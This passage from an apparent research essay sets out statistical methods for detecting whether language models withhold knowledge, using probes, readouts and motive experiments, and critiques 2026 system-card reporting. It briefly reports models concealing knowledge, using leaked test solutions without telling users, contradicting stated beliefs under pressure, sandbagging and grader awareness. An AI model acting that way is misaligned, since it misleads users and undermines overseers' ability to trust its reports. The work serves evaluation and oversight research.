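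The required n also grows when the state itself is rare. If S is present in 5% of cases instead of 40%, and the model again withholds in 20% of them, n is about 13,800. Most of the noise then comes from the readout's false positives. Using a readout with a false-positive rate of 1% would reduce n to about 4,600, so improving the readout may take less effort than running more conversations.

Using the same items in both conditions also helps. As in McNemar's test, only items whose result changes between the conditions then count. Let u be the share of items that become readout-only cases when the model has a reason to withhold, and d the share that stop being readout-only cases. The difference u − d is still θabc, and the number of items needed is

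n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [u + d − (u − d)²] / (u − d)²

With S present in 40% of cases again, the conversations needed per condition are:

| Withheld share | Different items | Same items, d = 1% | Same items, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 355 | 160 | 120 |
| 2% | 26,000 | 5,500 | 1,300 |

Averaging several runs of each item brings d closer to zero. If no item changes in the unexpected direction, six changes in the expected direction are enough for a p-value of 0.03.

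These formulas assume independent items. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for one that allowed for the shared repositories. Ordinary 95% intervals also become unreliable when an evaluator checks them repeatedly and stops once the result looks convincing. When the researchers recalculated these intervals after each of 3,000 cases, at least one interval missed the true value in 46.5% of runs. An evaluator should fix the sample size in advance or use wider intervals designed for repeated checks.

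### Searching many subgroups

An evaluator who finds no overall rise may then test each topic separately. With 20 independent topics and no withholding, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Testing each topic at 0.25% instead keeps the overall risk near 5%, but each topic then needs nearly twice as many items for the same power. The evaluator could also use half of the items to pick the suspicious topic and the other half to test it.

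Choosing a question's wording after seeing the results is a milder form of the same problem. Cooney and colleagues tried three versions of the Did-You-Lie question on 12 models. The original averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.828. Choosing the best version for each model afterwards would have raised this to 0.839, but some of that gain would probably disappear on new data.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether any withholding is present, not where it is. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story from the statistician John Tukey about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection with

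HC = √n × (share significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

A value of 2 or more suggests that some of the effects are real. The psychologist's results give −0.4.

Donoho and Jin's version, called higher criticism, checks many significance levels and keeps the largest value. For withheld knowledge, the evaluator would give each case a p-value, the chance that a candid case would have a difference D at least that large. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n p-values, the statistic is

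HC* = largest value of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)]

The maximum covers only the smaller p-values, for example the lowest half. Donoho and Jin also recommend leaving out any below 1/n, because a single p-value that is very small by chance could otherwise dominate the result.

One of their simulations has a million cases, of which 1,000 have a mean 2.04 standard deviations above the rest. These are the expected results for three ways of looking for the hidden group:

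| | No hidden group | 1,000 hidden cases | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases | 0 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| Cases above 2.04 | 20,700 | 21,200 | 3.4 |
| Cases above 4.08 | 23 | 43 | 4.3 |

The best of these places to look is at twice the hidden group's mean, where candid cases are very rare. Looking only for individually extreme cases would work poorly, because a cut-off strict enough for a million separate tests is about 5.3, and on average only about 0.5 hidden cases would exceed it. Higher criticism finds the useful cut-off even when the group's size and the gap are unknown, but it doesn't identify the hidden cases. About half of the 43 cases above 4.08 are candid, and about 980 hidden cases lie below it.

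The detection boundary is the smallest gap at which a group of a given rarity can be detected. As the sample grows, higher criticism succeeds if the gap is above the boundary, but every test fails if it is below, even one designed for the exact share and gap. For 10,000 cases, the boundary is about 1.5 standard deviations for 32 hidden cases, 2.1 for ten and 2.8 for three. For the rarest groups, looking at the most extreme cases works as well as higher criticism in theory.

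Detection in real samples can require much larger gaps than this. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations above the boundary, the expected statistic was below the approximate threshold even with ten billion cases. The theory is quite general, however. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, showed that higher criticism remains optimal for many other kinds of hidden group. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes groups that differ from the rest in spread as well as in mean, as withheld cases probably would.

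For language models, the main difficulty is estimating the noise accurately enough. If its standard deviation were 5% larger than the evaluator believed, a completely candid model would produce about 51 cases above 4.08, more than the hidden group does. The evaluator can estimate the noise distribution from neutral questions, but a candid case exceeds 4.08 only about once in 44,000, so this would take an enormous number of questions. Higher criticism is therefore better suited to screening large logs than to a typical evaluation.

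### How many alarms are true

A positive result can also mislead when S is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are lies, and a probe catches 73.2% of them (the corrected hit rate for the Apollo probe) but also wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In 10,000 answers, it will flag about 73 of the 100 lies and 99 of the 9,900 honest answers, so only about 43% of the flagged answers are lies. If 0.1% of the model's answers are lies, that figure falls to 7%.

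The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-positive rate, which here gives (1/99) × 73.2, or about 0.74 to 1.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows how this affects language models that check a paper's references. If 2% of references are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, which implies that it is about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of flags are correct, because its false-positive rate is much lower. Gemini also catches fewer bad references, so choosing a checker by detection rate alone would favour GPT-5.1, even though its flags are less often correct.

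Researchers have to measure the false-positive rate on the model and type of case they are studying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes whose cut-offs were meant to flag 5% of honest answers. The models in the test had used an answer key and said whether they would have given the same answer without it. On most of the larger models, the best probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and 0% to 7% of the honest answers. On two small models, the same probe and one other flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers. If 1% of answers were lies, a probe that caught every lie but had a 20% false-positive rate would flag so many honest answers that only about 5% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

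Checking a low false-positive rate takes a fairly large sample. If a readout flags none of 300 independent cases where S is absent, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. With only 50 such cases, it could be nearly 6%.

### Sending only disagreements to a reviewer

When two medical tests disagree, researchers often use a third to decide which is right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says this is typically not recommended because it biases the results.

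Reviewing only the disagreements makes the readout look more accurate, even if the reviewer decides by flipping a coin. In the earlier example where S is present in 5% of 1,000 cases, the report and the readout both show S in 50 cases, each alone shows it in 90, and neither does in 770. With the report as the reference, S counts as present in 140 cases, and the readout seems to find 50 of them, or 36%. Suppose a reviewer settles each of the 180 disagreements by flipping a coin. On average, the reviewer finds S in 45 of the readout-only cases and 45 of the report-only cases. S still counts as present in 140 cases, but the readout now seems to find 95 of them, or 68%. The coin flips carry no information, but they can turn the readout's apparent errors into successes and can't do the reverse, because nobody reviews the agreements.

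*Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement improved to 95.3% after further tests on 62 discrepant results, although 34 remained unresolved. The analysis in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is more careful. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers said this did not establish which result was correct, and they did not reclassify any results.

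Reviewing only the readout-only cases can mislead an evaluator looking for withholding. In the same example, about 85 of the 90 are false alarms, so a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would confirm about 13 cases, and roughly nine of those would be wrong.

This kind of review also misses withheld cases that the readout failed to detect, because they fall in the "neither" cell. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a study of screening trials, found that the bias depends partly on how common the disease is and how often two tests miss the same case. A reviewer should therefore see a random sample from all four cells, without knowing either verdict. The analysis should then weight each sampled case by the number of cases it represents.

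### What each analysis can exclude

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list the data each of their three audits requires and the kind of failure it detects. The same format is useful for comparing the wider set of analyses, with a column added for the explanation each analysis does not rule out.

| Analysis | Data needed | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint table and McNemar's test | Both verdicts on every case | Two judges with equal yes-rates | Different cut-offs or false-alarm rates |
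| Size and skew of differences | Scores on one scale, neutral questions | Symmetric noise, a constant offset | One-sided errors, capped scores |
| Repeats with paraphrases | Several runs per item | Sampling noise, accidents of wording | Stable mistakes and false beliefs |
| Latent class model | Three or more differently built indicators | Independent errors, if two reports share denials | Shared misunderstandings or difficulty |
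| Frozen readout with false-positive check | Comparable cases without S | False alarms as the cause of most flags | A real state with no motive to hide it |
| Below-chance test | Forced choices with an answer key | Guessing | False beliefs, a wrong key |
| Person-fit | Item difficulties from many models | Generally low ability | Uneven knowledge |
| Higher criticism | Many cases, very accurate noise distribution | The assumed noise | Slightly heavier tails |
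| Motive experiment | Same items with and without a reason | Errors unrelated to the reason | A prompt that changes beliefs or the readout |

The motive experiment is the most important of these, because every other method in the table can misclassify at least one stable, innocent error as withholding. But it needs a trustworthy readout, so it works best as part of a small default set.

An evaluation should first report the full joint table, including each judge's confidence and the ambiguous cases, so that readers can recalculate the results with other cut-offs. Running each item several times would show which disagreements persist. The evaluator should keep the readout frozen across conditions and measure its false-positive rate on cases that resemble the test but lack S. Before the motive experiment, the evaluator should preregister the items, prompts, cut-offs, sample size and main comparison.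 The experiment should also include placebo and evidence conditions.

Latent class models are worth adding only when an evaluator has three or more indicators built in different ways. A probe and a natural language autoencoder that read the same activations hardly count as separate indicators, and neither do several graders of the same transcript. The results should also show how much shared errors could change the estimate. In one simulated example from Ameur and colleagues, the true rate was 52.5%. A three-judge model that assumed independent errors estimated 50.2%, but allowing for the dependence actually present gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. An evaluator can't determine from the same three sets of verdicts how much dependence to allow for, so without labels for some cases, the result should be a range.

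Evaluations can reasonably report kappa, the raw disagreement rate and a gap in accuracy as descriptions of the data, but they should not count them as evidence of withholding. Low sensitivity, false alarms and a probe's training on labels can produce the same figures for a model that withholds nothing.

### Reporting in 2026

Anthropic's system cards include part of this default set. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic averaged three answers for each follow-up rating and published the correlations between its three measures of test awareness. It did not publish how often each combination of verdicts occurred, so readers can't tell how many transcripts had high readout scores but low ratings.

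Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability. Outside reviewers such as Simula could reanalyse a joint table, but they can't reconstruct one from three correlations.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, shows why evaluations should report the false-positive check beside the headline rate. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of episodes, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. One false alarm per thousand descriptions would be enough to produce this rate. Anthropic has some evidence that the signals are not all false alarms and thinks the true rate could be higher,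 but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

Anthropic checked a version of the next model, Mythos 5, and found little of this awareness in real coding sessions. It also suppressed the relevant directions in the model's activations, using a pair of sentences about a train as a placebo. The model then flagged minor decisions as judgment calls less often, and two similar habits also became less common. In another test, researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. This reduced the same habits, but the measured awareness fell only modestly. These experiments show that a representation of being graded can affect behaviour. They don't show whether the model had a reason to withhold it, because none of them varied the penalty for mentioning the grader.

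MASK, a benchmark that records what a model says it believes and then pressures it to say something else, comes closer to an experiment on motive. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 reports an honesty rate over 904 prompts, with a confidence interval. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models, usually when the system prompt steered it towards claims such as the moon landing being faked. Its reasoning acknowledged that these claims were false, so ignorance doesn't explain them. But MASK compares the model's answer under pressure with its own earlier answer, so it would miss anything the model conceals in both.

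The same card describes coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Using the solution shows that the model found it, so its actions are a good readout here. The results don't establish why the model said nothing, and the sample was too small to distinguish Mythos 5.1 statistically from several other Claude models.

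Null results need similar care. A grader model looked for sandbagging in 800 of Mythos 5.1's test transcripts, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the transcripts are a random sample, this result is still compatible with a sandbagging rate of up to about 0.4%. The limit doubles if the grader would catch only half of the real cases, and a grader that reads only the text may well catch fewer.

### What the default set would cost

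The obvious objection is that this would take too many resources. Developers release models every few weeks and already limit the resources they spend on safety tests. For example, Anthropic checked for hidden encoded content in the reasoning of an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 because the test was so resource-intensive. A preregistered plan can also commit the evaluator to a bad prompt or cut-off. A small pilot would reduce that risk, and the evaluator could still publish later analyses labelled as exploratory.

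Some of the recommended analyses would take little extra work. Anthropic had already calculated all three scores for every Mythos 5 audit transcript, so publishing a joint table would take almost no extra computation. A motive experiment with 355 conversations in each of two conditions would need 710 conversations, about a sixth of the roughly 4,100 investigations in the automated audit of Mythos 5.1. Adding placebo and evidence conditions of the same size would double the total.

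The audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 2,100 scenarios, most of them twice. If the two runs of each scenario differed in whether the model had a reason to withhold, and 1% of items changed in the unexpected direction by chance, the smallest withheld share the experiment could detect would be about 3.5% under the assumptions above. More than 1% would change by chance, because the auditing model improvises its side of the conversation. If 5% did, the smallest detectable share would be about 7%.

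The false-positive check may be harder to carry out than the experiment, because it needs real conversations as extreme as the audits, and Anthropic says it lacks a reliable source of them. Until such data exist, evaluators could run the motive experiment on ordinary subjects, where cases without S are easier to find, although a model may have less reason to hide anything about them.

Detecting a withheld share of 2% with different items in each condition would take about 52,000 conversations, more than 12 times the number of investigations in the whole audit. Few developers would run that many for every release. A smaller experiment is still useful if the system card reports the smallest withheld share the experiment could reliably have detected, because a null result from 355 conversations per condition does little to rule out that a model withholds knowledge in 2% of cases.
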